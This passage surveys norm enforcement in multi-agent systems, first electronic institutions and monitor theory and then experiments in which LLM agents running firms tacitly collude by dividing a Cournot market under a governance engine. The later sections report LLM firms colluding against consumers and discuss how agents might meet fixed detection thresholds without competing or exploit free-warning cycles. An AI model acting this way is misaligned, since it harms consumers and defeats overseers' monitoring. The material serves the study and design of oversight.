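| n3 | The buyer misses a payment deadline | The buyer must pay an extra 10% within another 30 days |
| n4 | The supplier has violated its duty to deliver | The contract ends |

If the buyer orders 100 units on day 5, the supplier must deliver them between day 8 and day 10. If day 10 passes without a delivery, the monitoring software records a deadline violation. This allows the buyer to react, but it does not yet mean that the supplier has violated the obligation.

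If the buyer waits without complaining and the goods arrive on day 12, the software records the obligation as fulfilled, and the buyer must pay 750 by day 42. The buyer can instead denounce the supplier in a message on day 11. The software then records a violation, the supplier can no longer fulfil the obligation, and n4 cancels the contract.

*A Context-based Institutional Normative Environment*, by Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira, expresses an earlier version of the model in temporal logic. In that version, a missed deadline was immediately a violation. The newer version leaves that judgement to the agent with the most at stake. A buyer with full shelves may prefer to keep a good supplier, while a buyer whose production line has stopped may need another at once. Whoever wrote the contract could hardly know on day 5 which would be true on day 10.

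The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that never denounces anybody lets its suppliers be late forever, because only a denunciation turns lateness into a violation. The four norms also treat buyers and suppliers differently, since a late buyer automatically owes the surcharge but a late supplier pays nothing if the buyer waits.

A buyer that does not pay the 750 owes a surcharge of 75. If it does not pay that either, n3 applies to the surcharge itself and adds 7.50, then 0.75, and so on, so the penalties never exceed 83.34, however long the buyer refuses to pay. The example has no stronger remedy for an unpaid supplier, so a real contract would need more norms.

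A smaller gap arises when the delivery and the denunciation carry the same timestamp and both arrive before the software applies its rules. The software then records neither a fulfilment nor a violation. Finer timestamps would make this rarer, and a rule about which message takes priority would prevent it.

ANTE depends on agents to report what happens outside it. Fornara and colleagues explain that agents may deal with each other without the institution detecting it. The institution recognises movements of goods, money and information only when trusted third parties, agents with the appropriate power, report them. A carrier might confirm deliveries, and a bank might confirm payments. ANTE's designers assume that agents want proof that they have kept their promises, which gives a supplier a reason to use a carrier whose reports the institution accepts.

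ANTE can report missed deadlines, as well as full violations, to a component that scores each agent's trustworthiness. Other agents can use these scores when they choose partners, so a supplier may lose future business over a late delivery that the buyer forgave.

An agent on ANTE must use a standard message language and the platform's vocabulary, but its owner can otherwise build it in any way. The agent must also be able to decide when to wait and when to denounce, which is a harder requirement to meet.

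Agents in ANTE do not have to negotiate every detail of a contract, because each contract belongs to a hierarchy of contexts and inherits norms from those above it. If the general rule gives buyers 30 days to pay and a particular contract gives them 60, the contract prevails. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira take the idea from the default rules of contract law, which fill in whatever the parties have left out. In their model, a contract can in principle override any inherited norm. This suits firms of similar strength, but it would not protect a small supplier from a large buyer who insists on removing every inconvenient default.

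### OCeAN, MANET and the missing record

OCeAN, developed mainly in Lugano, is a general model for specifying institutions that designers can reuse in different systems. Its name stands for ontology, commitments, authorisations and norms. MANET extends it by placing these institutions in a running environment of spaces that agents can enter and leave.

An obligation in OCeAN specifies who owes what to whom, the deadline, the conditions that activate it and the conditions that end it. The norm for the late delivery could require an agent in the supplier role to deliver the ordered quantity to the buyer by the agreed date, unless the buyer has cancelled. The designer writes the norm as a template, and the system fills in a new copy for each order.

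A promise can also create a commitment directly. In OCeAN, "promise" has a fixed meaning, so a supplier that promises 100 units by day 10 is committed to delivering them, whichever protocol the agents are following. In the Barcelona model, "promise" is only a label on a message, and the scene's designer has to specify its effects.

MANET's spaces register events, notify the agents that subscribed to them, and enforce the norms. Events can include physical ones, such as a delivery, if something connects them to the system. Lateness is harder to register because it means that an expected event has not happened.

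Part of the difficulty comes from OWL, a standard language for describing concepts on the web, which the OCeAN group adopted for its later work. Programs that reason with OWL normally treat a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If nobody has recorded a delivery by the end of day 10, the program cannot conclude that the supplier is late, because the goods may have arrived unrecorded. The OCeAN group therefore added a form of closed-world reasoning, in which the system concludes that the delivery did not take place before the deadline if it cannot infer that it did.

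This is reasonable as long as the records are reliable. If the carrier's report gets lost, the system will find a punctual supplier in breach. ANTE's software makes the same inference from a missing record, but the buyer can check its own warehouse before denouncing the supplier.

The consequences for the late supplier depend on the norms the designer has attached to the breach, and some of these may apply in other spaces. Suppose the contract is in one space and the marketplace runs its auctions in another. If the marketplace bars late suppliers from new auctions, news of the missed delivery must reach the auction space. Fornara and colleagues say that the model therefore needs a way for one space to notify another, and that designers must be able to make some events visible outside the space where they occur.

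Agents must use OCeAN's message types and the shared vocabulary. This lets the system work out at any moment what a given agent must do, may do, must not do and has the power to do. An agent could use that list to plan, and a designer could use it to check for contradictory duties.

The evidence for OCeAN and MANET consists mostly of prototypes. An early program that simulated an English auction scaled poorly with the number of agents and concepts, which was one reason the group moved to OWL. The group also ran an electronic energy market on MANET, in which agents for different kinds of producers offered energy to consumers. When Fornara and colleagues wrote their comparison, the OWL version was incomplete and designers could not check an institution's formal properties before it opened.

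### MOISE+, JaCaMo and the unfinished goal

MOISE+, introduced by Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier in 2002, describes an organisation through the goals its members share. The structural part of a specification defines roles and groups. The functional part breaks a common goal into smaller ones and collects these into missions. A third part states which roles may or must commit to which missions. JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems, combines a version of this model with the agent language Jason and with CArtAgO, a toolkit for building the shared environment.

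In JaCaMo, the buyer and the supplier could form a group whose common goal is to complete the order, with a plan of two steps, delivery and payment. The norm would require whoever plays the supplier to commit to a mission that contains the goal "deliver 100 units", with a deadline of day 10. Once the supplier has committed and the goal is ready to pursue, the platform creates an obligation for that agent to achieve it in time.

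If nobody has marked the goal as achieved by the end of day 10, the platform changes the obligation's status to unfulfilled and informs the agents. The agents then decide largely for themselves how to respond. A manager agent might extend the deadline, remove the supplier from the role or give the mission to another firm.

The basic arrangement has a weak point because the agent responsible for a goal is also the one that reports achieving it. A supplier could report success on day 10 while the goods were still in the factory, and payment would become the next step in the plan. A designer can prevent this by connecting the goal to a stock counter in the warehouse, or by adding the buyer's acceptance of the goods as a separate goal.

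JaCaMo works best with agents that can interpret roles, missions and obligations. A Jason agent receives a new obligation as an event, and its programmer decides whether the agent adopts the goal, ignores it or weighs it against others. This approach suits a team whose agents share the goal of making the order succeed. For trading partners with opposing interests, the designer has to add independent checks and penalties.

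### From principles to checkable rules

A promise to deliver 100 units by day 10 is easy to turn into a rule for software, but laws and company policies are often vaguer. Vazquez-Salceda's *The Use of Norms and Electronic Institutions in Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a regulation that forbids age discrimination among patients waiting for an organ. Computer procedures have no step called "discriminate" for a monitor to detect.

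His framework, HARMONIA, translates such norms from abstract principles into concrete norms, then rules, and finally procedures. A duty to distribute organs appropriately becomes a duty to check each organ's quality and its compatibility with the patient before assigning it. A rule about violations states the conditions that "police agents" look for, the sanction, and the steps the institution's own agents take to repair the situation. For the late delivery, the sanction might be a fine and the repair an emergency order from another supplier. A combined framework called OMNI draws mainly on HARMONIA and on OperA, a model of organisations from Virginia Dignum's doctoral thesis. OMNI organises agents' activities into scenes built around collective goals.

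### What the monitor can see

These systems can respond only to breaches that someone or something has observed. In *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) worked out what this limit means for any norm and any monitor.

A run is one complete possible history of a system, and a norm is the set of acceptable runs. A monitor, *m*, assigns to each run *r* a set *m*(*r*) of all the runs that the monitor cannot rule out when *r* happens. The monitor detects a violation only if every run in that set breaks the norm. If some break it and others comply, the monitor cannot determine whether a violation occurred.

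Suppose there are only three possible runs. The supplier delivers on day 9, delivers on day 12, or never delivers. The buyer can check the warehouse at the end of day 10 or day 15.

| What happens | What a check on day 10 leaves possible | What a check on day 15 leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery on day 9 | Day 9 | Day 9 or day 12 |
| Delivery on day 12 | Day 12 or never | Day 9 or day 12 |
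| No delivery | Day 12 or never | Never |

The check on day 15 detects a supplier who never delivers but misses one who delivers on day 12, because by day 15 the warehouse looks the same as if the goods had arrived on time. The check on day 10 detects both breaches.

Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if every violation it reports is real, complete if it reports every violation, and sufficient if it is both. The later check is sound but incomplete, and the earlier one is sufficient. But a buyer who wants to charge a small penalty for late goods and cancel the contract if they never arrive needs both checks. Combining two monitors leaves only the runs that neither rules out. If the goods arrive on day 12, the earlier check leaves "day 12 or never" and the later check leaves "day 9 or day 12", so together they leave only day 12.

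One example is a narrow stretch of road that two cars approach from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two cars must never be on the stretch at the same time. A simple monitor checks whether the car from the left gets through before the other. It detects a left-hand driver who pushes ahead and leaves first, but misses two cars that enter and leave together.

Three other monitors observe when the car from the left enters the narrow stretch. The first checks whether the other car is still waiting, the second whether it is already on the stretch, and the third whether it is entering at the same time. None is complete alone, but together they are sufficient. A designer may therefore be able to cover a complicated norm with several simple sensors.

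Monitors that sort runs by whether a temporal logic formula is true of them are always sound, so their only possible error is to miss a violation. When such a monitor reports a violation, every run compatible with its observations breaks the norm, and the actual run is always one of them.

That guarantee holds only if the monitor never rules out what really happened. A noisy camera or a carrier that records the wrong date can rule it out. Bulling and colleagues include such faulty monitors in their definitions but leave studying them in detail for later work. For a supplier facing a fine, their errors may matter more than the missed breaches.

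A designer can use a computer to check whether a set of monitors is sufficient for a norm. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary model checking for this logic. Existing techniques therefore apply, but no known method is fast in every large case.

If there are not enough monitors, the designer can add more. This costs money, and *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, studies where to place them on a limited budget. The designer can also change the norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour, where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 and the camera detects only speeds above 70. The camera catches a car at 80 but cannot tell 70 from 60, so it can never confirm that a driver obeyed the limit.

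Their method finds a norm that the available monitor can check perfectly and that misses as few violations of the original norm as possible. Here, that norm is a ban on driving faster than 70. They argue that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. The drawback is that publishing the weaker norm also lets every driver know that driving at 70 won't be punished.

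*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) gives contracts as a case where the norm cannot be changed to fit what monitors can observe. A buyer is unlikely to accept a deadline of day 15 instead of day 10 just because nobody checks the warehouse until day 15. The paper proposes that monitors instead reconstruct actions they did not see. If a camera at the factory shows the goods still there on day 11, they cannot have reached the buyer by day 10.

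Agents can also monitor each other. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) designs incentives for this, using ideas from systems in which participants earn and spend tokens, so that the operator does not have to pay for monitoring. Its simulations support the theory for populations as small as 1,000 agents. A contract between two firms has far fewer possible witnesses. The most obvious witness, the buyer, may gain from denying that the goods arrived, much as agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations gained from false reports. This is a good reason for ANTE to rely on third parties.

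### Who may change the rules

When many suppliers are late, somebody may need to change the norms or the penalties. In OCeAN, this is the human designer's job, and the model has no general operations for rewriting an institution while it runs. In the Barcelona model, staff agents can open new scenes from a prepared collection, but agents in the basic model have no general way to rewrite the specification. ANTE's agents can write new norms into their contracts, and the institution can adjust its sanctions.

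A fine large enough to deter deliberate violations can also drive away honest agents. Suppose the supplier could earn an extra 200 by selling the 100 units to someone else and delivering late. If the institution detects every late delivery, a fine of 250 makes this unprofitable. But an honest supplier with a one in ten chance of being delayed by bad weather would pay an average of 25 per order in fines. If it expects to earn only 20 from the order before fines, it will refuse to sign.

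Fornara and colleagues report that the ANTE group designed and experimentally evaluated adaptive sanctions, which aim to keep fines high enough to discourage deliberate breaches without making agents too reluctant to sign contracts. They add that the best kind of sanction depends on the population. If other agents cannot use information about a supplier's reputation, damaging that reputation has little effect and a fine is probably better.

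Eva Bou, Maite López-Sánchez and Juan Antonio Rodríguez-Aguilar gave this kind of adjustment a larger role in *Adaptation of Autonomic Electronic Institutions through Norms and Institutional Agents* (2007). An autonomic institution changes its own settings to meet explicit goals. Their test case was a traffic authority at a simulated road junction, which could change the fines for ignoring priority rules and the number of police agents on duty. Its goals included fewer accidents and fewer police. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful settings, searched for values that suited different populations of drivers.

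An electronic institution that tunes its own rules still relies on people to choose its goals and the settings it may change. In a traffic simulation, goals that give too much weight to saving money on police may lead to settings that result in more accidents. Simulated drivers with fixed habits are also easier to govern than agents that notice the tuning. A group of suppliers could deliver on time until the institution lowered the fine for breaking contracts, then all break their contracts at once.

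Changes also affect promises agents have already made. If the fine for lateness was 100 when the supplier signed on day 5 and rises to 250 on day 8, the supplier faces a risk it never agreed to. The designer could apply new fines only to new contracts, but the institution would then respond more slowly to a wave of breaches.

### Rigid rules and breakable ones

The best argument for rigid rules is that they avoid most of this enforcement, including judging excuses and trying to collect fines from agents that have disappeared. An institution can sometimes prevent even late delivery. At Blanes, the fish was already in the hall when the bidding began, so no seller could deliver it late. An electronic market could likewise accept only goods that are already in a warehouse under its control. But then suppliers could not sell goods they had yet to make, and buyers could not order goods to their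 own specifications.

Breakable rules make those trades possible. They also let the parties keep a contract when both would rather have it performed on day 12 than cancelled on day 10. Fornara and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the application, and suggest that electronic markets may need full regimentation while conflict resolution may not.

A designer can also let the supplier break its promise but make the penalty automatic, so that the supplier cannot refuse to pay. The supplier could pay a deposit of 75 when it signs the contract. If the carrier reports the delivery by day 10, the institution returns the money, and otherwise it gives the money to the buyer. However, a deposit of 75 would not stop a supplier that could earn 200 by breaking its promise, and a false report from the carrier would send the money to the wrong party.

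## LLM firms under a published system of sanctions

In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, LLM agents run two competing firms whose output is public. The governing software therefore has a complete record of what each firm produced, whereas an institution that fines late suppliers depends on someone to report the delivery. The software has to determine whether two firms that have never exchanged a message are colluding, and make them stop if they are.

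### Two firms and two products

The market comes from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* by Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024). It is a form of Cournot competition, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price then depends on total output. Two firms make two products, A and B, and the price of each product is:

```
P = 100 − Q/2
```

Here *Q* is the two firms' combined output of that product. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and Firm 2's costs are the reverse. Neither firm can make more than 100 units in a round.

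In the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. For product A, firm 1's most profitable output is 60 − *q*₂/2 units and firm 2's is 50 − *q*₁/2, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two firms' outputs. Both conditions hold when firm 1 makes 46.7 units and firm 2 makes 26.7, at a price of 63.3. At equilibrium, each firm earns about 1,444 a round from the two products together.

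The firms can earn more by dividing the market, so that firm 1 makes only A and firm 2 makes only B. Each then produces 60 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800.

This arrangement would not hold if the firms played only one round. If firm 2 keeps making 60 units of B, firm 1 can add 20 units of B to its 60 of A and earn an extra 200, while firm 2 loses 600. But in a repeated game firm 2 could retaliate by entering the market for A, and both firms might go back to earning 1,444. Fear of retaliation can sustain the arrangement without any agreement. The firms in the original study played 50 rounds but did not know the number, so they could not tell which round was the last, when retaliation would no longer matter.

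Lin and colleagues found that LLM firms divided the market. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm took over one product completely. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, was about 73% of its level under competition. However, the prompt had told the firms that making very little or none of a product could be justified when its costs were high, which comes close to suggesting the result. The prompt published by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues has no such hint, and their ungoverned firms still specialised heavily.

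### The three modules

The software has three modules. The experiment core computes prices and profits. The agent runtime sends each model its costs, up to 30 rounds of market history and its own earlier notes, then requests a quantity for each product. The governance engine checks for signs of collusion and applies sanctions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues partly credit electronic institutions for this separation, but it matches AMELI only roughly.

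| Module | Closest part of AMELI | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment core | The scene managers, which keep the shared state | AMELI's scene managers also judge messages, and staff agents such as the auctioneer help to run the market. Here a formula sets the price. |
| Agent runtime | The outside agents | An outside agent's owner controls it. Here the researchers write every firm's prompt. |
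| Governance engine | The governors and scene managers | AMELI checks a message before it takes effect. The engine examines the record of earlier rounds. |

The newer design separates the market from its rules more cleanly, so the researchers could change the rules without changing the market. This would be harder in an auction where the auctioneer both runs the sale and applies the rules. Separate modules also make it easier to trace a behaviour to the part of a system that produces it, the subject of *Where Reliability Lives* (2026).

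No governor mediates between a firm and the market. The experiment core rejects a plan to make 120 units because that exceeds the firm's capacity, but nothing blocks a plan to make 60 units of A and none of B. The engine can only respond afterwards, by imposing fines, which AMELI's basic operations lacked.

The agent runtime is not fully separate either, because the engine writes a notice into each firm's prompt every round. The owner of a real firm could delete the notice, but the fines would still apply.

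### The graph, the manifest and the log

A governance graph is a published graph of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. This one has five standings: active, warned, fined, credited and suspended. A firm that keeps breaking the rules moves from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. Other moves lead back to active.

The manifest is a file that contains the graph, the program that selects moves, and settings such as the size of the fines. The software publishes the manifest at the start of each run, before the firms make any decisions, and may then make only the moves the manifest declares. AMELI also runs an institution from a file, an ISLANDER specification, but that file mostly describes conversations, while the manifest describes how a firm's standing changes.

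Each rule in the manifest has six parts, in a format adapted from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. In the main rule against collusion, they are:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute (who) | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic (must, may or must not) | Must |
| Aim | Choose quantities independently |
| Object | The firm's decision about quantities |
| Condition | The Oracle detects evidence of collusion in public market data |
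| Or else | The firm moves from active to warned |

The Oracle is the part of the engine that detects violations. It is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds and makes no calls to a language model. It watches for four signals:

- The firms change their output sharply in the same direction in the same round.
- The firms' outputs of a product stay close to each other for several rounds.
- A product's market is highly concentrated. The measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, which for two firms runs from 0.5 (equal shares) to 1 (a monopoly).
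- A firm specialises in one product. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the firm's two outputs divided by their mean. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one.

The Oracle cannot observe whether a firm chose its quantities independently, so in practice a firm counts as breaking the rule whenever these signals cross their thresholds.

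Before carrying out a move, the Controller checks that the graph contains it, that the firm has the right standing and that no waiting period applies. It then applies any fine and records the decision in a log that the software can add to but not rewrite. Each entry includes a hash of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which rules were in force. Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers used a hash of their law in a similar way. A hash can reveal that somebody has altered the rules, but it can't stop an operator from running different software. In this experiment, the researchers operated everything themselves.

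Although the manifest is public, the notices reproduced from the firms' prompts leave out most of it. They list the kinds of behaviour under observation and the firm's penalties, but not the thresholds. The experiment therefore does not show how LLM firms behave when they can read exactly how much they can specialise without being penalised. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends hiding trigger conditions from participants so that their agents cannot game them, whereas a fully public manifest would disclose those conditions.

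### From warning to recovery

Suppose that by round 4, firm 1 makes 60 units of A and none of B, and firm 2 does the reverse. Each product now has an HHI of 1. The Oracle opens a case against firm 1, and the Controller moves the firm from active to warned.

The warning costs Firm 1 nothing. The firm's next prompt includes a notice that it is under review, advice to diversify, and its rival's standing. In one actual run, firms controlled by Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both under review in round 5, and the reviews were due to end in round 11.

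If firm 1 continues, it is fined 35% of its profit for a round or 200, whichever is greater. On a profit of 1,800, the fine is 630. That leaves 1,170, which is less than the firm would earn by competing. Repeated violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%.

To recover, firm 1 has to make both products again. It earns a credit after two clean rounds in a row and can use it to reduce its fine by one level. It can then return to active status through the credited standing, or directly if the evidence against it has cleared. A firm controlled by Gemini 2.5 Flash had regained good standing by round 23 of its run, while its rival was still under penalty.

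However, the firm's recovery depends partly on the other firm. The rules allow relief only when market concentration (HHI) is 0.65 or less, and both firms affect it. If firm 2 never makes any A, firm 1 is the only producer of A, no matter how much B firm 1 adds.

The last step on the ladder is suspension, which sets a firm's output to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Suspension completely overrides the firm's decision, so it is regimentation, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues stress that their institution does not rewrite firms' decisions. Their description does fit warnings and fines, which leave a firm free to carry on and pay. In a market of two firms, suspension also creates a monopoly. With the costs and prices above, the remaining firm would earn most by making 55 units of its cheaper product and 45 of the other, raising its profit to about 3,025 a round. The prices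 would be 72.5 and 77.5, both higher than under market division, so consumers would be worse off during the suspension than under the conduct it punished.

### How large a fine has to be

The researchers give a condition under which sanctions should be enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit:

```
pS ≥ Δπ
```

Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and *S* is the expected loss if it does. A firm should stop colluding if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain.

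With the original study's parameters, Δπ is 1,800 − 1,444, or about 356. The table shows how likely a one-round fine must be to cancel that gain.

| Fine rate | Loss on a profit of 1,800 | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 630 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 1,350 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 1,800 | 0.20 |

This illustration assumes complete market division and an independent chance of a fine in every round, and it ignores suspension and later fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report *p*.

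The result also depends on timing, because the condition compares the gain from one round with a sanction that may come only after several. If two firms divided the market for four rounds before receiving a single 35% fine, each would gain 1,422 and lose 630, so the fine would not deter them even if it were certain.

The free warning creates another loophole. A firm might collude until it receives a warning, stop until the warning expires, and then start again without ever paying. The paper lists these "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that future tests should look for.

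### What happened in the three regimes

The experiment compared three regimes. Ungoverned firms received no rules about competition. Firms in the constitutional regime (unrelated to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method) received a fixed text that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. The text included a warning that their decisions might be monitored, but firms that ignored the text were not penalized. Firms in the institutional regime were subject to the governance engine and received its notices.

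In three of the six configurations, the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) ran both firms. The other three each paired two different models. Each configuration had 15 runs per regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far concentration (HHI) and specialisation (CV) exceeded their Cournot–Nash levels. A run counts as severe if, for example, the HHI is more than 80% above its Cournot–Nash level or a firm's CV is more than 150% above its own.

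| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written prohibition reduced the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Pairing different models made little difference to these results, so having firms use different AI suppliers did not reliably prevent collusion.

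Across the 90 runs, the engine issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one of these in 81 runs. It rejected 244 other requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough. It also granted 30 credits, and firms used 24 of them. In the runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average.

The average of nearly five fines per run suggests that the threat of punishment alone was not enough to deter collusion. If firms had calculated in advance that collusion would be unprofitable, the engine would have imposed few fines. Many firms apparently stopped colluding only after they were fined, and some may have continued and kept paying the fines.

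The statistical evidence for a difference is good, but weaker than the smallest reported p-values suggest. Those values, below one in a trillion for the mean tier, treat the 90 runs in each regime as independent, though runs in the same configuration share their models and prompts. The researchers therefore also ran a permutation test with six observations, one per configuration. This test calculates how often the results would be this one-sided if each configuration were equally likely to move up or down. All six move the same way in two of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of directions, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031.

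This is the lowest value the test can produce with six configurations, so the test supports the direction of the effect but adds little about its size. The configurations also overlap, because the three mixed pairs use the same three models as the others.

### What the tiers count as collusion

Two of the Oracle's four signals, concentration and specialisation, also determine a run's tier. The institution fines firms for specialising and advises them in its notices to diversify, and the evaluation then counts diversification as success. The results are good evidence that the firms diversified but weaker evidence that consumers benefited, because the pooled results do not include prices.

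The two can differ. The table below applies the tier definitions to four possible markets, using the original study's costs and prices. In each market the two firms mirror each other.

| Market | Each firm's output (cheaper product, dearer product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot–Nash competition | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Market division | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
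| Restricted output, shared evenly | 30 and 30 | 70 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Heavy, specialised output | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

In the third market, the firms keep output low without dividing the products between them. Consumers pay as much as they would under market division, but the evaluation's tier records no evidence of collusion. Identical outputs might still trigger the Oracle's second signal.

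In the fourth market, consumers pay less than under competition, but the tier is the most severe. This case may be common. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that firms in the original study often produced more than a monopolist would and settled at allocations of about 80 and 5.

Mean total profit was 16% lower under the institution than without governance, which would fit with more competition. But the paper attributes the drop to both lower gains from collusion and the fines themselves, and does not report how much each contributed.

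The paper acknowledges that firms may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing. It also notes that the market has only two firms and no contracts, private information, or entry and exit, and it proposes tests with three or more firms that can communicate. According to the paper, the institution was designed for agents that try to evade it. Control-oriented oversight makes the same assumption about agents. However, these firms could only choose quantities, so they could not tamper with the Oracle or the log.

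### A tuned institution against a fixed prohibition

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to make a profit, while enforced consequences can change their behaviour. But the study's two regimes differ in more than enforcement.

The text of the prohibition stays the same throughout. It forbids specialising in one product while leaving the other to a competitor, but also tells each firm to choose the quantities that maximise its own profit. The institution's notice, which changes every round, reports the firm's standing, penalties and number of clean rounds, and directly tells the firm to diversify. A model might respond to that information and advice even if nobody collected the fines. A notice in round 25 stated that penalties "are being applied to your profits", although the firm's most recent penalty dated from round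 11.

The researchers also tuned the institution. They screened a small set of candidates, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion, tried the best ones on a second family of models, and varied the main settings of the one they selected. They then fixed the design and collected new runs for the comparison, so they didn't test the institution on the runs they had used to design it. They describe no similar search for an effective prohibition, so the experiment compares the best of several institutions with a single draft of a prompt.

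A fairer experiment would add four conditions: fines without notices, notices without fines, a tuned prohibition, and a prohibition that the software updates each round with the firm's market share.

### Later tests of warnings and fines

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports the closest test of fines without notices. Two firms, both run by DeepSeek-V3.1, set prices rather than quantities for 300 rounds. Garra scored the outcome on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

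The index averaged 0.57 when the prompt told firms to avoid actions that undermine profitability. A warning that the market was monitored reduced it to 0.24, and a hidden penalty that grew as a firm kept overcharging reduced it to 0.08. The firms saw only their lower profits, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. This suggests that penalties can work even when firms are not notified of them.

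Changing the business prompt had an even larger effect. When the prompt mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the index was −0.17 with no regulation. So the wording of an owner's instructions may matter more than a warning or a fine. The evidence is preliminary, since it comes from one model with seven runs per condition. Garra's significance tests also compare the two business prompts under each kind of regulation, rather than the warning with the penalty.

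Fines reduced collusion much less in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which used a similar pricing game and a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A second LLM, called the Warden, decided the fines. Collusion, measured on a profit index with the same endpoints, fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, a change well within the margin of error. The paper notes that fines had a larger effect in the Cournot market, but that profits stayed above the competitive level in both cases.

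Given the deterrence condition, a likely explanation is that the Warden's fines were too small. They were generally a few per cent of profit. Without fines, the firms earned an average of 27.36 a round, against 22.30 under competition, so about 18% of their profit came from charging more than the competitive price. A fine of a few per cent would not cancel this gain even if it were certain. The fines in the Cournot market, by contrast, started at 35%.

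Evidence on written prohibitions is also mixed. In the same paper, telling the small model to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and reduced profits. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction not to collude pushed prices almost down to cost, below the one-round Nash equilibrium, the kind of benchmark used in the Cournot experiment.

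A prohibition in a prompt can therefore work, at least with some models and in some markets. The better argument for external rules, such as fines, is that they don't depend on the firm's cooperation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that a firm may have no incentive to add a prohibition to its prompt, and a regulator may be unable to verify that it has.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) provides evidence that stating a rule and enforcing it have separate effects. In its simulations, a written constitution and an enforced guard each reduced policy violations to zero, by different mechanisms. In another test, agents shared a limited resource under a fixed cap, and telling them the cap changed how much they requested. The notices and fines in the Cournot experiment may also have had separate effects, but the results cannot distinguish them.

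All these interventions begin before or while the firms learn to collude, as *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes of the Cournot experiment and similar work. A regulator would more often step in after collusion was established. Sanctions in the Cournot runs started around round 5, so the runs do not show whether the same institution could break up a market division that had lasted for years.

### The wider theory

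*A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the same team's companion paper on the theory of Institutional AI, gives three reasons for governing AI agents from outside. Models may learn goals their developers did not intend. They may override safety instructions that get in the way of their goals. Agents that behave well individually may drift into collusion when they interact. The Cournot experiment bears mainly on the third reason, because its firms pursued profit, the goal set in their prompts.

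In this theory, a norm states what an agent must do, and a rule adds an "or else", which is the sanction for disobeying. By these definitions, training and prompts produce only norms. The institution turns them into rules by subtracting a sanction from the payoff of a forbidden action. If the sanction is larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking the rule, breaking it always leaves the agent worse off.

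This version of the argument leaves out *p*, so it assumes that the institution detects and punishes every violation. If it caught only half of them, the sanction would have to be twice as large.

A deeper problem is that the theory defines a good outcome as the one that maximises the players' combined payoffs. In the Cournot market the players are the firms, which together earn 3,600 a round when they divide the market and 2,889 when they compete, so the cartel is the social optimum by this definition. The cartel would count as a bad outcome only if the theory included consumers as players or a separate measure of their welfare.

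The companion paper also claims that institutions make safety easier to verify in large groups. Checking 100 agents individually and in pairs takes 100 individual checks and 4,950 pairwise checks, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. A governance graph needs checking only once, and the software then monitors each agent's standing.

That saving is probably smaller than it looks. Someone still has to establish that the sanctions exceed what agents could gain by colluding, and the answer may change as more agents join or more capable models replace the current ones. Because collusion involves more than one agent, the Oracle also has to compare agents' behaviour, which moves some of the difficulty of checking pairs into the design of the detector. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) also argues that principles taken from human institutions cannot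 be assumed to work for AI agents and should be treated as hypotheses to test.

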